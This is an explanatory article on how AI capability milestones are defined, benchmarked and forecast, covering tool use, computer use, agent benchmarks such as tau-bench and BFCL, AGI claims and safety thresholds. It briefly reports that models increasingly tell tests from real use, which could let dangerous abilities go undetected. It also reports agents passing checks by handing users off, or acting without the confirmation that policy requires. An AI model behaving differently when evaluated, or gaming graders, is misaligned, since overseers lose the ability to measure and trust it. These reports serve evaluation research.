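# Assessing and Forecasting Stepwise AI Capability Milestones

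## What a capability milestone is and why forecasters use them

A capability milestone is a stated threshold of ability that an artificial intelligence (AI) system either has or has not reached. It can be loosely worded, such as "can send a query to an outside program and use the answer," or more precise, such as "completes at least 70% of the tasks on a named test of office software." Forecasters estimate when systems will reach these milestones, and companies and governments base decisions on them.

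In 2023 and 2024, developers of general-purpose AI models began to offer three abilities that make convenient examples. Tool use means calling outside programs or services and using what they return. Multimodal perception means taking information from images, sound or video as well as text. Computer operation, usually called computer use by developers, means doing tasks in ordinary software by reading the screen, clicking and typing. An agent that operates a computer has to perceive the screen and call the tools that move the cursor, so computer operation also raises the harder question of how much anyone can learn about an ability in advance from the simpler abilities that go into it.

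### Models, agents and tests

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. It takes in data such as text or images and produces an output, most often text. A system is the model plus whatever makes it usable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, classes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. The distinction matters because the same model can pass a test in one system and fail it in another. Much of the difference comes from the scaffold (some developers say "harness"), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions.

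As a working definition, an agent is an AI model that acts in several steps and sees the results of its actions. The field has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares those of two companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines them by whether the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that makes a single tool call and one that pursues an objective over many steps can both be called agents, but they need quite different tests. Anyone who asks when "agents" will be able to do something therefore has to say which kind they mean.

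A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Because a bare score is hard to interpret, they often put it next to a human baseline, which is the score that a described group of people reached on the same test under stated conditions. For example, OpenAI's launch post *GPT-4* reports that the model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. The comparison group is clear enough, but the implications for legal work are much less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that systems often do better in tests than in practice.

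### A threshold and a scale

A continuous measure, such as the percentage of tasks completed, records how far a system has come. A milestone cuts that scale at one point. Let $s(t)$ be the best score that any system has reached by date $t$, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. The date of the milestone is then

$$T = \min\{t : s(t) \ge \tau\},$$

and a forecast is a probability that $T$ falls on or before some deadline.

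Reducing a benchmark score to whether it reaches a threshold discards information. OSWorld, for example, tests models on carrying out tasks on a computer as a person would. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on it in October 2024, while the next-best model of the same kind scored 7.7% and people generally score 70–75%. Later systems have scored far higher than both models. With a threshold of 70%, both models are recorded as "not reached", even though one scored nearly twice as high as the other. But a threshold also gives people an event they can date, bet on and act on without knowing what a one-point difference on OSWorld means.

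It also makes small differences in test conditions matter a lot. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports a second score, 22.0%, for the same model on the same benchmark when testers allowed it more steps per task. If someone had set a milestone at 20%, whether the model had reached it on launch day would have depended on the step limit.

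Companies use the word "milestone" more loosely than this. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 as its latest milestone in scaling up deep learning. Anthropic counted logical reasoning and image understanding among the milestones the field had passed by 2024. Neither company attached a threshold, so no earlier forecast of these milestones could have been clearly right or wrong.

Some smooth quantities are easier to predict than thresholds. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on company code that was not in the training data by extrapolating from models that used 10,000 times less computing power. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. But an employer or a ministry cannot tell from a loss figure what the model will be able to do, and OpenAI added in the post reporting this result that some capabilities were still hard to predict. It seems best to record the continuous score and apply a threshold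 only where somebody needs a yes-or-no answer.

### When the three abilities arrived

Tool use came first. A language model on its own can only "emit text", as OpenAI put it, so another process has to carry out any instructions in that text. Researchers had already built systems that did this. In February 2023, *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) described a model that inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text. The researchers ran the calls and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict, by a set margin, than making no call or getting no result. They then trained the model on the remaining calls in their original text. Given a sentence about 400 of 1,400 participants, the trained model calls a calculator, receives 0.29 and continues with "29%". The experiments allowed at most one call per input, so the system was far from an agent. Public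 access began on 23 March 2023, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) gave a small group of ChatGPT users a web browser, a program for running code and third-party services such as Expedia and Wolfram. The browser could fetch pages but could not submit forms. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) let developers describe their own tools to the model, which could then turn a question about the weather in Boston into a properly formatted request to a weather service.

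Multimodal perception has two possible dates in 2023. GPT-4 accepted images, including screenshots, when OpenAI announced it in March, but the company kept image input as a research preview. Paying ChatGPT users began to get it only after OpenAI published *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) on 25 September. They could then photograph the contents of a fridge and ask what to cook, or ask about a complicated graph. The voice feature in the same release shows the difference between a model and a system. The system could take spoken input, but its language model still worked with text. A separate program, Whisper, transcribed the user's speech, and another program turned the reply into sound.

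Computer operation followed on 22 October 2024, when Anthropic released a public beta in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could look at screenshots, move a cursor, click and type. Anthropic called it the first frontier model (roughly, one of the most capable of its day) to offer this in public beta, as did a case study by Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) at the National University of Singapore. The model had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming, and because it saw a series of still images, it could miss a notification that appeared briefly between them. While Anthropic's staff were filming demonstrations, it accidentally clicked something that stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. By 2026 Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, listed 17 actions, including scrolling, dragging and zooming.

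These are release dates, and an ability can exist well before a company offers it. Another model had already scored 7.7% on OSWorld when Claude's version came out, so Claude was not the first model that could complete tasks on a screen. "First frontier model in public beta" is a narrower claim and much easier to check. For image input, using the general release instead of the announcement moves the date by about six months.

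### Correcting one figure in a spreadsheet

Suppose a household budget is open in LibreOffice, a free office suite. The rent for March reads 1,540 and should read 1,450. The user asks an agent to correct the figure and save the file. With the kind of actions that Anthropic documents, the work might go like this (the coordinates are invented):

| Step | Call from the model | What the software returns | What the step draws on |
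|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take a screenshot | A picture of the whole screen | Tool use |
| 2 | Zoom in on the rent rows | An enlarged picture with legible digits | Perception to find the region, tool use to request it |
| 3 | Click at (412, 338) | "OK" | Perception to locate the cell, tool use to pass the coordinates |
| 4 | Type 1450 and press Return | "OK" | Tool use |
| 5 | Press Ctrl+S | "OK" | Tool use |
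| 6 | Take a screenshot | A picture of the sheet | Perception to check the result |

The three replies of "OK" mean only that the software performed the action. If the click landed one row too low, the agent has overwritten April's rent, and only the picture in step 6 will show the mistake. A model with tool use but no perception could not see which cell it was changing, and one with perception but no tool use could only tell the user which cell to change.

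Computer operation is a combined ability here because it needs several simpler skills together, including the component abilities of tool use and multimodal perception. Anthropic described its own work in much this way, as building on earlier research on tools and images. It also said the model had to count pixels accurately from the edge of the screen to the target, a skill that doesn't obviously belong to either component. Without that training, the model had difficulty giving mouse commands at all. A model could therefore be good at describing photographs and calling weather services and still click in the wrong place.

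The scaffold can also spoil the result. If the display is 2,560 pixels wide and the software shrinks each screenshot to 1,280, a click the model places at horizontal position 412 has to land at 824 on the real screen. Anthropic leaves that conversion to the developer, and if the developer forgets it, even a capable model will click in the wrong place every time.

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of an agent into five functions: perceive, anticipate, plan, act and verify. Perception and tool use cover the first function and most of "act". Anticipation would mean noticing, before typing, that the new number will overwrite a formula in the cell. Verification is step 6. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and advises developers to ask for a check after each step. So even in this small task, perception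 and tool use leave out a fair part of what the agent has to do.

An agent with a tool for running code could also change the number inside the file without looking at the screen, and the user would be just as happy. Whether that counts as computer operation depends on the milestone's wording.

### Who uses milestones

Forecasters need questions specific enough that a forecast can be proved wrong. "Will AI get much better at using computers?" is too vague for that. A better question is "Will a publicly available system score at least 70% on this benchmark by 31 December?", provided that it comes with resolution criteria, the written rules by which someone will settle it. Forecasts of this general kind have reached official audiences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation.

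Companies use thresholds to trigger safety measures. A Frontier AI Safety Framework is a developer's written plan of the form "if our systems reach this predefined threshold, then we will take these measures", and by the same report's count 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. This lets a company decide how to respond before it faces the pressure of a launch. When Anthropic released computer use, for example, it checked the new model against its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and concluded that the model remained at AI Safety Level 2, so existing safeguards were enough. Anthropic then argued that it was better to release the ability early, while the stakes were low, than to add it later to a more dangerous model. Computer use was thus a milestone for usefulness that crossed no threshold for danger, and a forecast of when models would reach it would have been a poor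 guide to when they would become dangerous enough to cross one.

Governments are moving in the same direction, more slowly. The American and British AI safety institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and a small number of jurisdictions have begun to require some risk management practices by law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for officials, in which early rules may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Agreeing on a threshold in advance is one way to address this, though it works only if the test detects the ability. The same report notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected.

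Researchers use milestones to decide what to measure, and their choices leave gaps. Of the 64 benchmarks for software agents and robots that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 5 explicitly tested anticipation and 3 tested verification. Most test action, or only whether the final result was correct. A forecaster asking when agents will reliably notice their own mistakes would have very few existing tests to use.

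### From an ability to a scored forecast

In the budget example, someone might want to know when AI will be able to handle a household's spreadsheets. The forecaster first has to define the milestone by stating which systems and tasks count, what level of success is required, and whether the system may edit the file with code. Nobody can observe "handles spreadsheets" directly, so the forecaster also needs an operationalization, meaning a concrete test and rule that stand in for the ability (for example, 200 budget tasks and a program that inspects the saved files). If a company then announces a score of 71% against a threshold of 70%, somebody has to decide whether the system has reached the milestone, which involves asking how many attempts it had and who ran the test.

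Those rules give a forecast a definite meaning. One person might give a 30% chance that a system reaches the milestone by the end of next year, and another might give 80%. After the deadline, the resolution criteria determine whether a system reached it, and both people receive a score. If they had written the rules afterwards, each could have interpreted "handles spreadsheets" in their own favor.

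## How to state a milestone so that it can be judged

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived," and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is commonly understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. As the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither of them gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and the field has no generally accepted test. Neither statement could therefore have settled a bet on AGI by 2027. *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, a letter that the education company DeepLearning.AI published in early 2026, argues that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually justify the promise by using a much lower standard for AGI.

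### Proxies and degenerate solutions

A good milestone is clear, easy to check, and relevant to something people care about, such as an ability that current systems lack or an effect on the economy. These requirements conflict because the things people care about tend to be hard to define and check. Whoever writes the milestone is therefore tempted to substitute something easier to measure.

A proxy is an easily scored task that stands in for the ability of interest, and it misleads when the two are correlated in people but not in machines. In the early days of computing, people used chess as a proxy for thinking because it was easy to score and good human players do seem to reason. Programs then learned to play superb chess by searching through positions and applying rules of thumb, without anything that resembles general reasoning. The bar exam is a weak proxy for legal ability for the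 same reason. Its questions are short and self-contained, which suits a model that has read an enormous amount of text. When GPT-4 passed in 2023, it still invented facts, lost its way in long arguments and had no lasting memory of a case, all of which would be serious faults in a practicing lawyer.

One remedy is to define milestones by real tasks with economic consequences. Forecasts about self-driving cars, a real task, have been notoriously optimistic, while forecasts about artificial tests have often been too pessimistic. This fits the idea that proxies are easier for machines than the real tasks they stand for, though a single example of a real task is weak evidence for a general rule.

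A degenerate solution meets the wording of a milestone but misses its purpose. For example, a program called Racter met the milestone "an AI writes a published book" in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, about 120 pages of stories, aphorisms and imagined conversations, most of them close to nonsense. It was probably published only because a computer wrote it. Any milestone of the form "an AI does this for the first time" can have the same problem, since a single fluke is enough to meet it. A program could meet the milestone "an AI contributes to open-source software without supervision" by correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation.

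A better version would draw a random sample of open requests from a fixed list of software projects and require the projects' maintainers to accept the AI's solutions to, say, 40% of them, so that a fluke wouldn't be enough. But once AI can handle the easy requests, people will use it to clear them, leaving open the ones it can't handle. The score could then stay flat while the AI's ability grows. Freezing the list of requests today would prevent this, but the maintainers can't be relied on to keep judging old requests, so someone else would have to. The real solutions may also end up in the training data of later models.

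### What a full statement has to fix

A milestone needs to specify eight things: the system, the population of tasks, the permitted aids, the reliability, the comparison group, the cost, the deadline and the judge. Changing any of these can change whether the milestone has been met.

The permitted aids can change a model's score dramatically. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two best scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in a standard scaffold, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% in a scaffold that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. As with Claude's step limit on OSWorld, whether the model had reached a 90% milestone would depend on the test conditions. ARC Prize also let the model write and run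 its own code in a third test, but did not treat this as a fair comparison with the human testers, who had no such tool.

The comparison group also needs to be defined precisely. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill. For each level of a game, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. Because the baseline excludes players who gave up, it is harder to beat than the median of everyone who tried.

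A milestone that reads "more cheaply than a human" could be judged met or unmet depending on how the human's cost is calculated. The testers received $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted before bonuses. ARC Prize also priced the electricity that would power a brain for the same time and got 0.067 cents per game. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second.

Reliability matters most for long tasks. In late 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, extended a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. It projected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete 16-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, but only 3-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. The choice of tasks matters too. Redwood guessed that the lengths would be only half as long for engineering jobs inside an AI company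 as for the benchmark's tasks.

Even "the system" can be ambiguous when several systems contribute to a result. As the AGI Society observes, abilities that systems show together are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. In the same month as the AGI announcements, for example, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and that the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it.

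### From "AI can use a computer" to a rule

"AI can use a computer" came true in October 2024 if it only means clicking and typing, but it may still be false if it means doing the work of a competent office assistant. "A publicly available AI can do most office tasks on a computer" is better, but people could still disagree about "most" and "office tasks." The statements in the right-hand column below are more precise. Their numbers are invented, and other choices would work as well, as long as someone makes them beforehand.

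| What to fix | What the loose wording leaves open | One possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| System | Unreleased models, or several systems together | One system that any adult in the United States can pay to use, unchanged during the test |
| Tasks | Anything from one click to a month of bookkeeping | 200 tasks, drawn at random from a secret pool of 2,000 that office workers wrote from their own spreadsheet and document work |
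| Aids | Code, web searches, hints from people | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard only, with no scripts, command line, internet or human help |
| Reliability | One lucky success | One attempt per task, with every task counted |
| Comparison group | "As well as a person" | The share of tasks completed by 50 office workers with two years' experience, each attempting 20 of the 200 under the same limits |
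| Cost | No limit | At most $5 and 30 minutes per task |
| Deadline | None | A published result by 31 December 2028 |
| Judge | Whoever makes the announcement | A testing body named in advance, with no financial tie to the developer, using a program that inspects the saved files |

The system reaches the milestone if it completes at least as large a share of the tasks as the workers do. If nobody has published a result by the deadline, the answer is no.

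Awkward cases are a good way to test such a rule. If a developer reports 95% from its own trial, the result doesn't count, because the developer isn't the judge. If a system uses the mouse to open the spreadsheet's macro editor and types a short program that makes the changes, strangers would disagree about whether it met the condition "mouse and keyboard only," but the ban on scripts rules it out. Someone who wants to hand over the household accounts might find a single attempt per task too lenient, because a system that succeeds 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, will get the same task right three times in a row only about 51% of the time ($0.8^3 = 0.512$).

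Making the rule this precise narrows the question. The reader wanted to know whether AI can use a computer and will instead learn whether it can do 200 office tasks without scripts, which is again a proxy. A different rule would suit an employer who is happy for the AI to use scripts. It therefore helps to write down, next to the rule, the question it stands in for and who wants the answer.

### Schemes of levels

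Several organisations have proposed ladders of AI ability instead of single milestones. A ladder gives people a shared vocabulary and a rough order of events, but the best-known ladders specify only a few of the eight items.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, from 2023, separates how well a system performs from how broad its abilities are. It defines performance by comparison with skilled adults, so a "competent" system matches at least the median and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, but it doesn't specify the tasks to compare them on. OpenAI's five stages, which became public in 2024, run from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to AI that can do the work of an organisation. They name kinds of system but specify almost nothing else, so an "agent" that books a table and one that runs a project for a month could both count as third-stage. The Organisation for Economic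 Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI capability indicators in 2025. They describe five levels for each of nine abilities, including language, vision and manipulation of objects, which helps prevent a system that is strong in one area from being judged strong in all. Experts decide which levels current AI has reached, but descriptions still leave more room for argument than scores.

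A milestone that includes percentages can still be too vague to judge. *AI Capabilities Forecasts*, a personal blog post loosely based on DeepMind's levels, defines "replacement level AGI" as better than over 90% of humans at over 90% of tasks. It gives a 15% chance of this by the end of 2027, 30% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. But it doesn't specify which tasks to include, and the result would depend on whether they were weighted by hours worked or each kind was counted once. The post also doesn't name a test or a judge. It puts ability and autonomy on one scale, assuming that they rise together, so a brilliant system that needs constant supervision has no obvious place on it.

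### A milestone made of four tests

Another approach is to join several precise tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put such a question to forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. It requires a single unified system to do all of the following:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which.
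- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, from images of the pages.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Let $T_i$ be the date on which some system first passes test $i$, and $T$ the date on which one system has passed all four. Then

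$$T \ge \max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4), \qquad P(T \le t) \le \min_i P(T_i \le t).$$

If AI is certain to pass three of the tests by a deadline and has a 30% chance of passing the fourth, the whole milestone has at most a 30% chance of being met. Further progress on the other three doesn't help.

Readers disagree about which test will be passed last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from 2023, picks the Turing test because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who can keep pressing on any weak point they find. According to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, sees only the Atari game as unfinished. These views conflict largely because of how the Turing test is worded.

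The Loebner Prize no longer exists. In its 2018 finals, four judges each questioned a program and a person side by side for 25 minutes in each of four rounds. The 2019 contest dropped that format, and there has been none since. The rules for winning silver aren't clear either. In the 2023 post, a program has to fool half the judges, while other accounts require that the judges can't tell it from a human. Under the first rule, even a perfect imitation, which leaves every judge to guess, would fool fewer than two of four judges with probability

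$$\frac{1 + 4}{2^4} = \frac{5}{16} \approx 31\%.$$

It would therefore fail almost a third of the time, and nobody has said how many contests a system must win to pass "reliably."

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people talk for five minutes with a person and an AI system at once. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, convinced them that it was the human 73% of the time. The model passed that Turing test, but this doesn't settle whether the Loebner condition has been met, because Metaculus's administrators have read the condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. The result could easily be different after 25 minutes with an expert. The date the condition is met also depends partly on whether anyone arranges a suitable contest.

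The forecasts have moved later. On Metaculus, the median was 2026 in early 2025, February 2027 by the middle of that year, and 23 June 2028 by mid-2026. The median for Anthony's question was October 2027 in late October 2025. The passing of time may explain most of this shift, rather than growing pessimism about AI. The early 2025 forecast put about a quarter of the probability on 2025 or earlier. Once that year had passed without a resolution, the median should have moved to the old forecast's 62.5% point, somewhere between 2026 and 2029, and the mid-2026 median is in that range. It is still odd that a year and a half of rapid progress didn't bring the date forward, unless forecasters were thinking about the contest as much as about the models.

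The missing contest could delay the question's milestone, but narrow training could also let a system meet it too early. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical case in which someone trains an existing model further on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and the Atari game. The resulting single system could handle these tasks and explain its answers, yet it needn't be any more general than before.

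Requiring most of the tests rather than all would help with the first fault. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed ten very different tasks and, as the AGI Society reports, would treat success at any eight as strong evidence of generality. The two slowest or worst-worded tasks then can't delay the date when the milestone is met. Using ten varied tasks also makes it harder, though not impossible, to pass by training narrowly for the tests.

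### Making "powerful AI" testable

Forecasters often have to work with a prediction that somebody else has worded. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier described a system that works on its own for days or weeks and runs as millions of fast copies. Redwood Research tried to turn this into something that could turn out false, and settled on three things that such AI should be able to do:

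1. Carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as it would proceed with human labor.
2. Do virtually all of the remote research work at any given company or laboratory in most scientific fields.
3. Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The second and third don't require AI to replace everyone at once, since there might not be enough computing power for that. Redwood Research would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of the three by the start of July 2027, which is a generous reading of "early 2027." Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

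This is a great improvement, but the rule is clearer about failure than about success. If AI fails at all three, Anthropic was wrong, but if it can automate AI research and not most office jobs, the rule doesn't determine who was right. Redwood Research thinks the first item would be fairly easy to settle for people who work at AI companies, but they have a stake in the answer, and outsiders may have to wait for evidence if a company keeps its best system to itself.

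The prediction also lacked a clear probability. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its blog post, but its formal submission said that such systems "could emerge" in that period. Redwood Research assumed about 50%. The difference matters for scoring because a forecaster who says 50% should be wrong half the time, so one failure would not discredit them.

Redwood Research worked out what should happen before July 2027 if Anthropic's forecast was right, so that the forecast could be judged earlier. AI would make Anthropic's research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and virtually replace them by December. Because these checkpoints are Redwood Research's reconstruction, missing one would be evidence against Anthropic's forecast but would not strictly refute it. Redwood Research itself expected a speed-up of about 1.75 times by the end of 2026. Amodei's intermediate prediction, that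 AI would soon write 90% of code, turned out to be a poor proxy for how much AI speeds up engineers. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them only 20–40% faster when it was probably already writing most of their code.

### Reaching a threshold and ruling it out

If the system fails the office test in the table, a forecasting question only needs to resolve to "no." A safety team deciding whether a model could, for example, carry out a dangerous cyberattack needs good grounds for thinking that the model can't, and a failed test alone is not enough.

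Passing a test demonstrates an ability only if nothing without the ability could pass. Chess failed as a test of thinking because a machine could play well without thinking. A failure rules the ability out only if anything with the ability would have passed. That requires good elicitation, meaning enough effort to get the model to show its full ability. If a model clicks in the wrong place because a developer forgot to convert the coordinates, its failure is little evidence about its limits.

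For several years, benchmarks worked tolerably well for ruling out dangerous capabilities. If a model couldn't do fairly easy tasks in some area, it was reasonable to conclude that it couldn't do the dangerous ones. This stops working once a model passes nearly everything, as was happening by early 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks of about 12 hours half of the time, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. Only a dozen or so of METR's tasks were still reliably beyond the best models, too few to locate the limit. Opus 4.6 also reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out AI Safety Level 4, a stricter tier of its safety policy, for earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level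 remote researcher at the company. They said no and may well have been right, but outsiders have reason to be wary of a company's survey of its own employees.

Harder tests would again leave some room to measure improvement, but they are expensive to make. If METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each and had two specialists attempt every one to set a human baseline, the attempts alone would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models might also master the tasks before the collection was finished. Controlled studies of how much AI helps people with real work give more direct evidence, but they take months, and a newer model is usually out by then. Independent auditors with access to a company's internal information could weigh several kinds of evidence together, though such arrangements were only getting started in early 2026.

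Unsolved problems are another option, since there are no answers to copy. Testers can compare several models fairly by giving them the same problems at the same time, but a problem is of little use for testing later models once its solution is public. Solving an open problem shows that a model can do something new, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks ability, since everyone else has failed too.

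## Choosing a test and a scoring rule: tool use

Suppose someone had asked in 2022 when AI would be able to use tools. Three answers are defensible, because tests of tool use demand very different things. One is February 2023, when Toolformer could call a calculator in the middle of a sentence. Another is some time before March 2026, when Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* reported that text agents were completing about 85% of a set of customer service tasks. The same post also supports a third answer, "not yet," because the best model, GPT-5.2, completed only about 25% of tasks in a simulated bank where an agent first had to find the relevant rules among 698 documents.

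### Four grades of tool use

The easiest grade is making one correct call, with the right function name and sensible arguments. Choosing among many tools is harder, because several may look plausible and sometimes the right choice is to use none. The next grade is chaining calls, where the result of one feeds into the next, such as looking up a customer's number, using it to find an order, and using the order to find an item. The last grade is keeping track of a changing situation with a user. The user may reveal details slowly or change their mind, and each call alters the records that later calls depend on.

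Early tests were near the bottom of this range. Toolformer was limited to one call per input, so it couldn't chain calls. The 2023 benchmark API-Bank had 53 tools and 264 dialogues. According to *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024), API-Bank's scores measured call accuracy and the overlap in wording between the model's reply and a reference reply. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers later moved from checking single calls to checking whole tasks.

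The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the University of California, Berkeley, has grown in the same direction. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the project's own page, lists four versions. The first tested single calls, several calls at once and choices between functions. The second added functions and requests from companies and open-source developers, the third added conversations of several turns, and the fourth added web search, memory and sensitivity to format. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) gives results on the fourth version for Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model:

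| What the model has to do | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Make one call to a Python function | 95.8% |
| Choose the right function from several | 96.0% |
| Make no call when no function fits | 80.0% |
| Complete a conversation of several turns | 63.5% |
| The same, with a needed function missing | 50.0% |
| The same, with a needed detail missing | 38.5% |
| Store facts and look them up later | 16.1% |

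With a threshold of 90%, the first two rows show that this model can use tools, and the other five show that it can't. Even the top row's result depends on the programming language, since the model passed only 62% of the equivalent tasks in Java. Other models show a similar gap. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (October 2026) reported that another small model scored 94.5% on choosing a function and 21.9% on conversations. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that the best models at the time excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks, so skill at single calls is weak evidence that a model can complete whole tasks.

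A model that never calls a tool would easily meet a milestone that included only the row about making no call. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* also tested Goedel-Prover, a model specialised in proving theorems, which scored 95.8% on that row, well above Qwen3-32B, but passed only 10.8% of the single Python calls. It did well at declining to use tools because it had almost stopped using them.

### Matching the form, running the call and checking the result

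A test needs a rule for what counts as a pass. BFCL scores single calls mainly by their form. A program splits the model's call into its parts (the function's name, each argument and its type) and compares them with a reference answer. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this method, unlike a comparison of raw text, allows arguments to appear in a different order. It also takes little compute and gives the same result every time, which is why *Notation Matters* (2026) rates BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses. Lassiter and Bent describe measures that score the choice of tool separately from its arguments, so a tester can see which was wrong.

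Form matching rejects correct calls that whoever wrote the reference didn't foresee. *Switchcraft* (2026) lists cases in which BFCL's checker rejected correct calls because they had arguments nested inside other arguments. Form matching also can't show whether a call would have worked. A request to book seat 14A can match the reference even if the airline's system would refuse it because the seat is taken.

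Running the call catches that. According to the documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit, the tester in BFCL's version executes the model's call and checks that it runs correctly. But a call can run without error and still be wrong, for instance if it moves a flight to 12 May when the customer said 21 May. A correct call can also fail because an outside service is down.

Checking the end state means ignoring the agent's tool calls and looking at the state of the system when the agent finishes. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a guest asks for a quiet hotel room, and the agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request. But the field for special requests is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. A grader who reads only the final message might pass the agent.

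*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is built around end states. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves more, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". It can look things up in any order and phrase its replies in any way.

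This method can also give wrong scores. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process the return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy but produces the same final database. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a user asked to return two orders and the agent simply transferred the user to a human. The agent passed because the expected final database was identical to the starting one. In another task, the user cancelled two reservations and asked for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The agent correctly answered $708, but failed because the checker searched for "1628," a total that included flights the user was cancelling.

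### The tau-bench family

τ-bench comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. The original version had 115 tasks in a shop and 50 at an airline. In 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, averaged 61.2% in the shop and 35.2% at the airline, while GPT-3.5 managed 20.0% and 10.8%. Yao and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without the written policy. Its score dropped by only 4.4 points in the shop but by 22.4 points at the airline. Most of its success in the shop evidently came from common sense, so anyone who wants to know whether agents follow unfamiliar rules should look at the airline tasks.

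τ²-Bench followed in June 2025. It added 114 tasks in telecom support, where, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, the user can call tools as well as the agent. The agent may therefore have to talk the user through a repair that only the user can carry out.

The March 2026 version added the bank and spoken conversations. When Sierra gave the model exactly the documents it needed for the bank tasks, the success rate rose only to 40%, so search wasn't the main difficulty. Voice agents from three companies completed 31–51% of tasks in clean audio and 26–38% with realistic noise, accents and interruptions. Text models that don't reason before answering completed about 54%. One misheard letter in a name or confirmation code could stop the agent from verifying the customer, which made all the later steps fail.

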